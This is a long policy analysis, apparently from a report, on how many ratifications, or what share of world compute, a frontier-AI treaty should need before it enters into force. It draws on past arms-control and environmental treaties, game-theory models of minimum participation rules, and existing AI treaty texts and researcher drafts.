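The supporters' argument from history is stronger. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) finds that the ban has fewer members than older weapons treaties had at the same age, but that in recent years it has gained them at roughly the rate the Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty once did. China and France stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than twenty years and joined in 1992. But that treaty, unlike the nuclear ban, had the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain as members from the start and let China and France keep their weapons.

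Landmines are the usual example of a weapon successfully stigmatised by a treaty, because many countries outside the 1997 Mine Ban Convention stopped making or trading them. But even this stigma has limits, as five European members, all neighbours of Russia or its ally Belarus, decided in 2025 to leave the convention.

Still, the critics' charge is about who joined, and the threshold had little to do with that. If Article 15 had required all nine nuclear-armed states to ratify, they would have the same weapons today, and the 75 states that did join would have no treaty in force, no meetings and no programme for test victims. A low threshold lets a treaty start without the states it most needs, but it doesn't keep them out unless starting early removes a reason to join. Nothing in the record of the nuclear ban suggests that any armed state was ever close to joining.

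An AI treaty could also avoid much of the emptiness that critics see in the nuclear ban by setting duties that countries without a leading AI developer can act on. These countries still have data centres, government contracts and millions of people using American and Chinese models, and can regulate all of them, whereas countries without nuclear weapons have no warheads to restrict. The critics' objection would still apply to an AI treaty that merely obliged countries such as Kenya and Iceland not to train dangerous frontier models.

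### How long states took to reach the number

The table compares five treaties that entered into force by reaching a set number of ratifications. The months run from the day each treaty opened for signature to the day it reached that number, rounded to the nearest month.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Opened for signature | Threshold met | Months | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Convention | 40 | 3 December 1997 | 16 September 1998 | 9 | 1 March 1999 |
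| Arms Trade Treaty | 50 | 3 June 2013 | 25 September 2014 | 16 | 24 December 2014 |
| High Seas Treaty | 60 | 20 September 2023 | 19 September 2025 | 24 | 17 January 2026 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 50 | 20 September 2017 | 24 October 2020 | 37 | 22 January 2021 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 | 13 January 1993 | 31 October 1996 | 46 | 29 April 1997 |

The number of ratifications required explains only part of the difference in how long these treaties took to enter into force. The High Seas Treaty needed ten more ratifications than the nuclear ban and got them in a year less. The pandemic and the opposition of powerful allies probably slowed the nuclear ban somewhat. The Chemical Weapons Convention was slow, at least in part, because members had to set up national authorities and prepare their chemical industries for inspections. An AI treaty with mandatory testing and inspections would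 be more like that convention than like the Mine Ban, which most early members could join without building new institutions.

These five are also all successes. The Vienna Convention took more than ten years to get its 35 ratifications, and a 1997 UN convention on shared rivers took about seventeen to get the same number. Few governments felt any urgency about either, and the same could happen with an AI treaty if the alarm of 2026 faded.

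The Chemical Weapons Convention also shows that a treaty requiring only a number of ratifications can still start with the great powers as members. Once Hungary deposited the sixty-fifth ratification, everyone knew the convention would enter into force 180 days later, whoever else had joined. The United States and China both ratified on 25 April 1997, four days before that deadline. They had helped negotiate the convention and stood to lose influence and chemical trade by staying out, so a deadline alone would be unlikely to bring them into an AI treaty they opposed.

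### Twenty, forty or sixty ratifications for an AI treaty

The nuclear ban received its twentieth instrument after 16 months, its fortieth after 34 and its sixtieth after 54. The ranges below, which use the nuclear ban as a guide to the slow end and faster treaties as a guide to the fast end, seem realistic for an AI treaty that a committed group of governments wanted. The Mine Ban Treaty went faster. A treaty with demanding inspections would more likely fall in the slower half.

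| Ratifications needed | Likely wait after opening for signature | Members required |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 to 1½ years | As many countries as backed the September 2026 Call at its launch |
| 40 | 1¼ to 3 years | All 29 countries reported to have backed the Call, and 11 more |
| 60 | 2 to 4½ years | All 29, and 31 more |

A waiting period like the nuclear ban's would add another three months. Governments would first have to write the treaty. That took less than four months in 2017 for the nuclear ban, but nearly five years of formal talks for the High Seas Treaty.

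Membership of the nuclear ban does not help predict which countries would ratify an AI treaty. Of the 20 countries whose leaders launched the Call, only Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa are parties to the ban. In 2017, the Netherlands cast the only vote against the ban, and Singapore was the only country to abstain. Many of the Call's supporters have well-staffed ministries and AI laws, which should help them ratify an AI treaty fairly quickly. The countries needed to get from 29 to 60 may find it harder.

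All these waits are long by the standards of AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention took about 46 months to get its 65 ratifications. About the same time passed between 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, then a program that answered typed questions, and the day leaders launched the Call, citing AI systems that had broken into real-world systems. A treaty that opened for signature at the start of 2028 and needed sixty ratifications might not enter into force until 2032. By then, any definition of a dangerous model in its articles would be several generations old. The nuclear ban's amendment procedure would not help, because two thirds of the parties must vote for a change and a majority must then ratify it before it binds anyone. An AI treaty would have to let its parties update technical definitions by a simpler vote.

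On timing alone, twenty is the best of the three numbers. The extra states needed to reach forty or sixty could still join later, and a higher number would not help bring in the United States or China. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, the treaty would not end merely because withdrawals took its membership below twenty. The weakness of this rule is that any twenty states could satisfy it. Twenty small countries with no AI companies and hardly any data centres could bring the treaty into force while Germany, Canada and Singapore were still debating it.

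## Requiring a share of the regulated activity, and how thresholds change the reason to join

A weighted threshold would stop twenty small countries from bringing an AI treaty into force on their own, because the ratifying states would also need to account for a set share of the activity the treaty regulates. Environmental treaties have used weighted thresholds since the 1980s. How well the thresholds worked depended mostly on which states held the largest shares and whether they wanted the treaty.

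### Four environmental treaties and their arithmetic

| Treaty | States required | Share required | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 | Two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | 1 January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 | 55 per cent of listed industrialised states' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | 16 February 2005 |
| Ballast Water Convention (2004) | 30 | 35 per cent of world merchant shipping tonnage | 8 September 2017 |
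| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 | An estimated 55 per cent of world greenhouse gas emissions | 4 November 2016 |

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under *Article 16*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, eleven states could bring the treaty into force if they represented two-thirds of 1986 consumption of these chemicals. Countries that together accounted for more than a third of consumption could therefore have blocked the treaty by staying out. It was to take effect on 1 January 1989, or on the ninetieth day after states met the conditions if that came later. A footnote in the copy at Qanoon.om records that states met the conditions in time. The United States, one of the largest consumers, had pushed for the treaty and ratified it in April 1988, so it had no wish to block it.

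Under the same article, an instrument from a regional organisation does not count in addition to those of its member states. Without this rule, the European Union and its 27 members could count as 28 ratifications of any treaty that the EU might join.

The Kyoto Protocol's entry-into-force clause did not name Russia, but it gave Russia a veto if the United States stayed out. In a table in the report of the conference that adopted the protocol, UNFCCC, the UN climate secretariat, put the United States at 36.1 per cent of the listed 1990 emissions and Russia at 17.4 per cent. Without the United States, the other listed countries accounted for 63.9 per cent, enough to meet the threshold for entry into force, but without Russia as well, the share fell to 46.5 per cent, which was too low.

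The Kyoto Protocol's threshold of 55 states was the easier one to meet. The UN Treaty Collection's register of deposits, *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, shows that Iceland became the fifty-fifth state to ratify on 23 May 2002. The fifteen countries then in the EU ratified eight days later. Only three of the first 55 states (the Czech Republic, Romania and Iceland) appeared in the emissions table, and together they had 2.5 per cent of the total. A requirement based only on the number of states would therefore have been met by states with almost none of the emissions that the protocol was written to cut.

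President George W. Bush had withdrawn American support in 2001, and Australia stayed out until 2007. These two refusals left less than seven percentage points to spare, so one more refusal, by either Japan or Germany, would have blocked the protocol, but both ratified. By July 2003 the ratifying states held about 44 per cent, and only Russia or the United States could supply the rest.

UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* describes Russia's ratification as vital once the Americans had left. Russia could ask for something in return. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization, and Vladimir Putin said the same day that this would help Kyoto's chances in Moscow. Russia could also comply easily, because the protocol let it keep its emissions at their 1990 level and its industry had shrunk a great deal since then. Russia ratified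 in November 2004, and the protocol entered into force ninety days later without the United States, which never ratified it.

The Paris Agreement uses the same two thresholds but counts emissions from every country. By 21 September 2016, 60 parties had joined, including 31 that joined that day at an event organised by the UN Secretary-General (Bioenergy International; Espinosa, *Paris Agreement Sails Past Another Milestone*, 2016). The emissions threshold took two more weeks to meet. *Paris Agreement* (2016), a United Nations notice to governments, records that both thresholds were met on 5 October, when 74 parties accounted for 58.82 per cent of emissions.

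The United States and China had joined together that September, with about 38 per cent of world emissions between them. The other states' 62 per cent would have been enough to start the agreement, but Russia had about 7.5 per cent and did not join until 2019. Without the two largest emitters, the total would therefore have fallen just short of the required share. Paris also let each country choose its own target, which made it much easier to join than a treaty with fixed limits. The required share applied only at the start, so the agreement has remained in force even though the United States has since left twice. It has 194 parties, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* page.

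The Ballast Water Convention makes ships treat the water they carry for balance, so that they don't spread foreign species. To enter into force, it needed thirty states with 35 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage, and it had enough states long before it had enough tonnage. Indonesia's ratification in November 2015 seemed to bring the total close, but Seatrade Maritime reported that Indonesia's fleet turned out to be smaller than its documents showed. Finland, with 0.14 per cent of the world fleet, eventually took the total past 35 per cent. Chambers, in *Finnish ballast water convention approval to trigger global ratification*, expected the new total to be 35.01 per cent, while the UN's shipping agency announced 35.1441 per cent, with 52 parties (IMO, 2016). The gap between the two figures was nearly as large as Finland's whole fleet. PortNews explained at the time that nobody could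 be sure the convention would enter into force until the agency had calculated the total.

The trouble arose partly because the total kept changing as ships changed flags and fleets grew. Montreal and Kyoto avoided this by fixing a base year, and Kyoto also attached a table of the figures. But the table covered only the 34 states that had submitted their data by December 1997. Ukraine, a large industrial emitter, had not, so its ratification in 2004 added nothing to the share.

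### World computing capacity as the weight

Computing power, or compute, is the obvious thing for an AI treaty to count, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips. The United States and China are often said to host about 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, repeats this figure without a source. The figure appears to come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiled a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers. It found that, as of March 2025, about 75 per cent of the total performance in the dataset was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China.

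These numbers are less certain than Kyoto's. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, though they think the split between countries is broadly representative. They also warn that a machine's location does not show who uses it, since companies rent out many of these systems over the internet.

Epoch AI, a research institute, used customs records and chip production data to make a newer estimate of where new AI computing power has gone. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reports that the United States received about 72 per cent of the computing power supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10 per cent. That leaves at least 18 per cent for all other countries, but their share is probably shrinking, because the American share of new supply reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. These figures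 cover deliveries, which are not quite the same as the installed capacity that Pilz and colleagues measured.

The table shows whose ratification a treaty would need at different required shares of world compute. It treats China's share of recent supply as a full 10 per cent.

| Ratifications needed | March 2025 capacity | Supply from 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither power's | Up to 10 per cent | Up to 18 per cent |
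| At least one of the two | Above 10 per cent | Above 18 per cent |
| The United States', whatever China does | Above 25 per cent | Above 28 per cent |
| Both | Above 85 per cent | Above 90 per cent |

A clause that copied Kyoto's 55 per cent would therefore make American ratification compulsory, just as if the treaty had named the United States. With a threshold of 20 per cent, the treaty could not start if both the United States and China stayed out, on either set of figures.

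The limits in the top row are also too generous, because the treaty would reach them only if every other country with AI computers joined. A requirement of 5 per cent would be more realistic, but it would look very weak in a treaty about controlling frontier AI. Even 5 per cent might be more than the EU could supply, since NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* puts the EU's share of world compute below that.

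Other ways of counting compute give different results. If it is counted by owner, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If only the compute used to train frontier models is counted, the United States and China have nearly all of it, according to a dashboard that Poleg built from Epoch AI's data, and no group of states without them could meet even a small requirement. Governments would argue about the method before the percentage, and some of the evidence would be unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having been smuggled into China through Malaysia. Official figures might well credit those chips to the wrong country.

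### Weights that leave the two powers without a veto

The simplest fix is to leave the United States and China out of the total. The treaty could enter into force once states with, say, 40 per cent of the AI computing capacity outside the two countries with the most have joined. Kyoto did something similar by counting only industrialised states' emissions, which excluded China's. Neither country could then block the treaty by refusing to join, and the clause would not have to name them.

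Counting only the compute of states other than the two powers could give the EU a veto. If those states hold 10 per cent of world compute and the EU has almost 5, the EU has nearly half of the compute that counts, so a requirement much above 50 per cent could not be met without it. The shares could also change between signature and ratification. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, so one large new site in the United Arab Emirates or India might be enough to shift them. An annex with fixed figures would solve this second problem, if negotiators could agree on the figures.

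A weight based on the chip supply chain would favour countries that have few data centres but make something the whole industry needs. The Netherlands builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

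But a treaty can't require a percentage of supply-chain positions, because they don't add up to a total. Counting chip design would also restore the American veto, since companies in the United States account for more than 95 per cent of AI accelerators (the chips that do most AI computation), according to an Oxford analysis reported in Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*. Counting manufacture would give most of the weight to Taiwan, which is not a UN member and would almost certainly be unable to ratify. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Requiring some number of countries from a list of chip-making countries to join would work better than requiring a percentage.

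Market size has the advantage that official statistics cover it. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's economic output and China about a sixth, which leaves well over half for everyone else. The EU, Canada and Australia together produce about a fifth, so a requirement of 20 per cent of world output would be demanding but possible. Market size is also a useful measure because the parties' main leverage over foreign AI companies is that those companies want to sell in their markets. It would not measure whether a country had any data centres to inspect or anyone able to inspect them.

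The fourth option is to require ratification by any four parties from a list of seven. ECFR names seven AI middle powers: the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Unlike the test ban's list, this one would give nobody a veto, because blocking the treaty would take four refusals. The International Atomic Energy Agency was created under a similar rule, which required ratification by any three of five named states.

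Australia, Canada and the president of the European Commission backed the September Call for control of frontier models at its launch. If Australia, Canada and the EU all ratified a treaty, only one more of the seven would be needed. Getting a fourth may be hard. ECFR says that most middle powers currently care more about innovation than about regulating AI, and gives Japan and India as examples. Requiring any four of the seven is still probably the best of these weights. Anyone can check whether the condition is met without estimating compute, and it would stop twenty countries with no AI industry from bringing the treaty into force alone. Its main weakness is that the list of seven will become outdated.

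A looser version could count countries with relevant facilities. The Oxford analysis found that only 33 countries have data centres able to train or run AI models, and only 24 have the computing needed to train advanced ones. A treaty could require twenty ratifications, including at least eight from those 24 countries. The list would have to be fixed as of an agreed date, since countries will keep building data centres.

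### Why a threshold can give a state a reason to join

A threshold tests whether enough of the right states have joined, but it can also change whether they want to join. Economists who study environmental treaties call any such condition a minimum participation rule. Scott Barrett, whose work since the early 1990s shaped much of this field, starts from the fact that no authority can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it. A treaty therefore has to be worth joining for each member, even though states outside it also benefit from cleaner air.

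Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why countries that know they are tempted to free-ride would bind themselves with a minimum participation rule. They model treaty-making as a three-stage game that determines both the minimum and the number of members. In their model, some but not all countries join, and the minimum keeps the group stable.

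Suppose that ten states can each pay 3 for a precaution that gives every one of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. Paying leaves a state 2 worse off whatever the others do, so no state pays and none benefits, even though each would gain 7 if all ten paid (10 in benefits minus the cost of 3).

A treaty could require the precaution but bind nobody until a threshold of T states have joined, and end if membership falls below T. With exactly T members, each gets T in benefits and pays 3, for a gain of T − 3. If one leaves, the treaty collapses and that state gets nothing, so every member prefers to stay as long as T is more than 3. A state outside the treaty already gets T without paying. If it joined, it would get one more unit of benefit and pay 3, leaving it 2 worse off, so exactly T states join.

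| Threshold T | Gain for each member | Gain for each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 42 |
| 8 | 5 | 8 | 56 |
| 10 | 7 | No outsiders | 70 |

A threshold of ten is best if every state is willing to join, but worst if two never will, because the treaty then never starts and no one gains anything. This is roughly what happened to the test ban. With a threshold of eight, the other eight states can go ahead, and each gains 5. The two absent states gain 8 each without contributing, which members will resent, but the members still do much better than with no treaty.

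The two refusals even make it easier to hold the other eight together. If all ten were possible members and the treaty needed eight, each state would prefer to be one of the two that stayed out and still gained 8, and several might wait to see who else joined. Once everyone knows that two will never join, each of the remaining eight knows that the treaty fails without it. Russia was in this position under Kyoto after the United States left. But negotiators rarely know exactly how many states are willing to join. If they set the threshold at eight and a third state also refuses, only seven are left and no state gains anything. A threshold of six would be safer, but two states that might have joined could then stay out, and each member's gain would fall from 5 to 3.

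The threshold gives states no reason to join once the treaty is in force. A state outside a treaty of eight already receives a benefit of 8. Joining would raise that benefit to 9 but cost the state 3, leaving it 2 worse off. The threshold gave the original members a reason to join because the treaty would have failed if any of them had refused, but a latecomer's refusal would not end the treaty. The threshold alone will therefore never bring in the United States or China, and the treaty needs another inducement worth more than 2, such as the trade rules and fund that the Montreal Protocol used.

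### When two states matter more than the other eight

The game's least realistic assumption for AI is that all ten states are equal. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, by Hans-Peter Weikard, Leo Wangler and Andreas Freytag, covers the case in which states differ. The ten-state game can be adapted to show why these differences matter.

Suppose that restraint by each of the two absent states would give every state 10 units of benefit instead of 1, because those two do most of the dangerous work. Full participation would then give each state 28 units, 8 from the eight smaller states and 20 from the two large ones. A treaty of the eight still gives each member a gain of 5 and holds together for the same reason as before. But it now secures only 8 of the 28 available units, or 29 per cent, instead of 8 of 10, a difference that a count of ratifications would not show.

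A weighted threshold would reveal it but would not supply the missing 20 units. If the treaty required half of the possible benefit, it would not enter into force, and the eight would each lose the 5 they could have had. A high weight makes sense only if it might lead a large state to join, as it may have done with Russia.

The larger numbers also change the bargaining over a latecomer. If restraint cost one of the two powers only 3, it would restrain itself without any treaty, since it would get 10 back. Its refusal suggests it puts the cost higher. Suppose the cost is 15, so that joining would leave it 5 worse off. Its restraint would be worth 10 to each of the eight members, or 80 in total, which is far more than they would need to make up its loss of 5. Starting without a large state can therefore be worthwhile even if the first treaty achieves little, provided the members keep something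 to offer it later. It is unclear whether middle powers have anything the United States would accept in return for joining.

### What people do in laboratory versions

*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) notes that almost all environmental treaties have a minimum participation rule, but that little is known about how well such rules promote cooperation. In its experiments, players voted on the minimum themselves.

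Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl published a closely related experiment in 2009. Players in groups of four could keep their money or put it into a common fund that benefited everyone. They could first join an organisation that would make its members contribute, but it took effect only if everyone who had joined voted for it. In theory, three players should sometimes have gone ahead and let the fourth free-ride, because they would still have earned more than with no organisation. Players often formed organisations, and cooperation rose. But they usually went ahead only when all four had joined, and often voted an organisation down when somebody had stayed out.

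This effect could undermine the treaty of eight. Its members would each gain 5 while the two absent states each gained 8, and some governments might prefer no treaty to one that rewarded the United States and China for refusing. India's objections to the test ban were somewhat similar. The effect may be weaker in real negotiations, because a government has more at stake than a student playing for small sums and can take longer to decide, but it probably does not disappear.

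Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a different kind of threshold in 2012. Groups of ten players could avoid a large shared loss by together contributing enough money. When the players knew the required amount, most groups reached it. When they knew only a range for it, contributions fell well short and nearly all groups suffered the loss. The threshold represented a climate tipping point rather than a treaty clause, but the result is still a reason to prefer a condition that states can check for themselves. If a treaty required a share of world compute that nobody could measure to within several percentage points, governments would have to guess whether their own ratification mattered.

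### Where the game fits AI badly

In the game, each state that joins adds to the benefit, but this isn't true for some AI risks. If a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, restraint by eight states might be worth very little while two others carried on, and companies might move their work to countries outside the treaty. Other measures work better than they would in the game. A country that tests foreign models before its hospitals and ministries use them, for example, gets most of the benefit itself, whether or not anyone else joins. A treaty built around duties like these would depend much less on a well-chosen threshold, because its members would have little reason to free-ride.

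The game also leaves out rivalry. Its absent states care only about their own gains and losses, whereas the United States and China each fear falling behind the other. Each may be willing to accept restraint if its rival does too, but consider it reckless otherwise. No threshold among the other states can remove that fear, though an obligation that loosens if the other power goes ahead might help.

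The most practical mismatch with real treaties is what happens when a member leaves. Members of the treaty of eight stay because any departure would end it. Real treaties usually remain in force when members leave, which is the default under the Vienna Convention. Under that rule, a state that left the treaty of eight would still receive 7 from the others and contribute nothing, which is better than the 5 it gained as a member, so the threshold would bring the eight states in but would not keep them there.

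Drafters could copy the game more closely by having the treaty end if membership fell below the threshold. But any one of the eight states could then end it by leaving, perhaps after a change of government or under pressure from the United States or China. A milder clause would require the parties to meet at that point and decide by majority whether to suspend the most burdensome duties. Each state would have a weaker reason to stay than in the game, but the treaty's institutions would survive a departure.

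## What AI treaty texts have chosen so far

The first binding international treaty on AI needs only five ratifications to enter into force, but more than two years after it opened for signature, it had received one. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. China has since founded an AI organisation with its own treaty, and researchers have drafted several more. The final clauses of these texts vary widely, partly because their authors disagree about whether an AI treaty is worth starting without both the United States and China.

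### Five ratifications in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September that year. Parties must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they need not limit the training of frontier models.

Article 30 requires five signatories, "including at least three member States of the Council of Europe", to consent to be bound. Three months must then pass, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the following month. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January 2027, for instance, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

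By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs four more ratifications to enter into force. At least three must come from members of the Council of Europe, because the EU is not a member.

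The EU's role probably explains some of the delay. None of its 27 member countries has signed separately, because the EU is joining on their behalf. All 27 belong to the Council of Europe, so the three Council members that must ratify will have to come from the other 19. Fifteen of those have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, any of which could presumably ratify if its government wanted to. The convention requires little that they don't already do, and they may feel no urgency.

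This way of counting the EU would also affect a frontier AI treaty. Eight of the 20 countries that launched the September Call for control of frontier models are EU members. If the EU joined a treaty in their place, the same 20 backers would supply only 13 ratifications, seven short of a threshold of 20. Drafters should find out whether EU countries will ratify separately before they set the threshold.

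States outside the Council of Europe can join its AI convention in two ways. The eleven that helped draft it may sign and ratify without anyone's permission, and five of them have signed so far: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Any other state can join only after the convention is in force and only by invitation, which under Article 31 requires the parties' "unanimous consent".

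China took no part in the drafting, so any single party could keep it out, including the United States if it ratified first. A treaty meant to include both powers should not copy this rule, especially as China already complains about closed and exclusive groupings.

### What it cost to keep the United States in the talks

According to Javadi's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, the EU and the United States led the 18 months of negotiation. Non-governmental organisations were kept off the drafting committee at the United States' request, but 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part in wider discussions.

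The larger concession concerned private companies. The EU wanted the convention to cover companies and governments alike, as its AI Act does. The United States and its non-European allies wanted the option not to do this, and Javadi thinks the Americans might have left the talks if they had been refused it. Under Article 3, the convention therefore applies fully only to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a party must address the risks "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose of the Convention", either by applying the convention's obligations or by taking other measures it considers appropriate. AI systems used for national security are exempt altogether.

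Private companies train nearly all frontier models, so a similar concession in a frontier treaty would remove most of its substance. The United States signed the convention on the first day, but the Biden administration had less than five months left in office. Its successor opposes global AI rules and has not ratified. The United States has not withdrawn its signature, so it nominally still has a duty not to defeat the convention's object and purpose. But the text leaves governments so much discretion that it is hard to think of an American act that would clearly breach this duty. The other governments have gained very little from their concessions.

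The concession does less damage than it might have, because it lets each party choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to private companies or take other measures. Norway declared on signing that it would apply the obligations, and the EU has said it will do so through the AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. If negotiators have to make a concession to one reluctant power, they should write it as a choice for each party, so that willing states can still accept the stricter duty. They could also make the option lapse if the state that asked for it has not ratified within, say, three years.

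### China's organisation in Shanghai

The World AI Cooperation Organization took much less time to set up. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The next day, Xi Jinping called its establishment a milestone in the history of AI, Kenya's state broadcaster KBC reported in *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*.

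SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists 37 members of WAICO in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but not the United States or any EU country. Three of them (Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa) also backed the September Call.

Many of these members may have signed the agreement but not ratified it. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam joined by signing on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and would normally still have to ratify. China's legislature ratified the agreement only in the autumn. In *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, a personal blog post relaying a foreign ministry briefing, Mchunu (2026) reports that China described itself as taking the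 lead in ratifying, which suggests that few others had done so by November. Neither Xinhua nor SESEC gives the number of ratifications the agreement needs, so it is unclear whether it is in force.

The same briefing referred to 38 founding members, whereas Xinhua had used that title for the 29 countries that signed on the first day. China seems to have extended it to countries that signed later. China gives up nothing by doing so, and the title may well have encouraged some of those countries to sign.

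Any state can join, according to SESEC, and the organisation's Council can admit non-members as observers. The United States could therefore join or observe, though its present government is very unlikely to do either.

The Shanghai agreement shows that one of the two powers can quickly found an AI body without the other. But it requires much less of its members than a treaty on frontier models would. The body's work is mainly training, joint research and matching countries that need AI technology with those that supply it. Most members have limited technical capabilities, and SESEC leaves open whether they will adopt Chinese-led standards. A treaty led by middle powers would compete with this offer for the support of countries such as Kenya, which may reasonably ask what they would gain from the treaty.

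### Drafts by researchers

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a draft treaty that would ban AI systems that took more than 10^24 computing operations to develop, and regulate those above 10^21. Under Article XIII, it would enter into force 60 days after "the deposit of the second instrument of ratification". Two ratifications is the lowest possible threshold for a treaty between states. A state that joined later would be bound on the thirtieth day after its own deposit.

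Any two states could therefore bring this treaty into force, but its duties give small states a good reason not to. Parties must prohibit the development, possession and use of systems above the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much computing to train. If Iceland and Kenya were the first two parties, they would have to stop their own citizens from using such models while the companies that made them carried on as before.

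The draft would also close for signature when it entered into force, which could happen within months with a threshold of two. Later members would have to accede, which binds a state in a single step. A sympathetic American president could then no longer sign the treaty to show support and leave ratification to a future Senate.

The draft also has no article on amendments and no rule for voting on changes to the limits, which the parties would meet in Geneva to review at least once a year. It does not mention reservations either. Under the Vienna Convention, a state could then join with any reservation compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, so the United States or China could try to join with large exceptions.

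Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the opposite approach. Their agreement aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would appoint the director of the technical body, approve inspections and set the budget, which its members would fund. Each member could veto any decision. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them.

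The draft's closing articles cover revision and withdrawal but give no rule for entry into force or accession. Unless the negotiators agreed otherwise, the Vienna Convention's default would apply, and the treaty would enter into force only once every negotiating state had consented to be bound. The omission hardly matters for the United States and China, because without them the Council would have no members and could not appoint a director or approve an inspection. In effect, the draft's institutions require both countries to join, even though its final clauses do not.

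This design also affects enforcement. As a last resort, parties could sabotage or attack facilities where people were trying to build superintelligence, including in non-party states. The United States and China together might be able to threaten this credibly, but a group of middle powers could not credibly threaten it against either of them, and most would refuse to ratify a treaty that suggested they should.

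*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Government AI safety institutes would audit models above a computing threshold. The treaty is conditional in that parties would have to pause development of a model if the institutes found it unacceptably dangerous. The proposal lists provisions but has no final clauses. The paper does state that for the treaty to be effective, the parties "would need to include the US and China".

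One reason is that the most thorough audits need access to a model's inner workings, and research cited by Scholefield and colleagues suggests that institutes may get this access only for models developed in their own countries. Without American or Chinese participation, a network of institutes could still test many frontier models from the outside, but it might have to rely on companies to volunteer deeper access.

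Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, one of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, would create a joint international laboratory. Only this laboratory could develop models above 10^23 operations, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10^25. A share in the laboratory might be a good reason to join later, but the laboratory would have a monopoly on powerful models only if the United States and China had already told their own companies to stop developing them.

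| Text | What starts it | Can it start without both powers? | How the two would join | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Five ratifications, three of them from Council members | Yes | The United States by ratifying; China by unanimous invitation | Duties of private companies |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Number not given by Xinhua or SESEC | China has ratified; the United States is absent | Open to any state | Limits on AI development |
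| Miotti | Two ratifications | Yes | Accession, binding after 30 days | Amendments, reservations and voting |
| Scher and colleagues | No rule in the closing articles | No, because they alone form its first Council | As founders | Entry into force and later accession |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No rule | Possible in law, but ineffective in the proposers' view | As founders | All final clauses |

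### Whether to start without the two powers

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt to dangerous AI development "must extend to all countries" to be effective, because if only cautious developers stop, the rest will carry on. In late 2025 they estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China paused together, without enforcement elsewhere, it would probably take a couple of years for somebody else to catch up. By the same reasoning, a pause by Norway, Canada and Singapore would gain no time, since the leading companies are not there.

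They also think the order of joining matters. A coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions on those that still refused. Middle powers have much less to offer or to threaten others with. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the campaign group PauseAI favours a similar order, with the United States and China first and the EU next.

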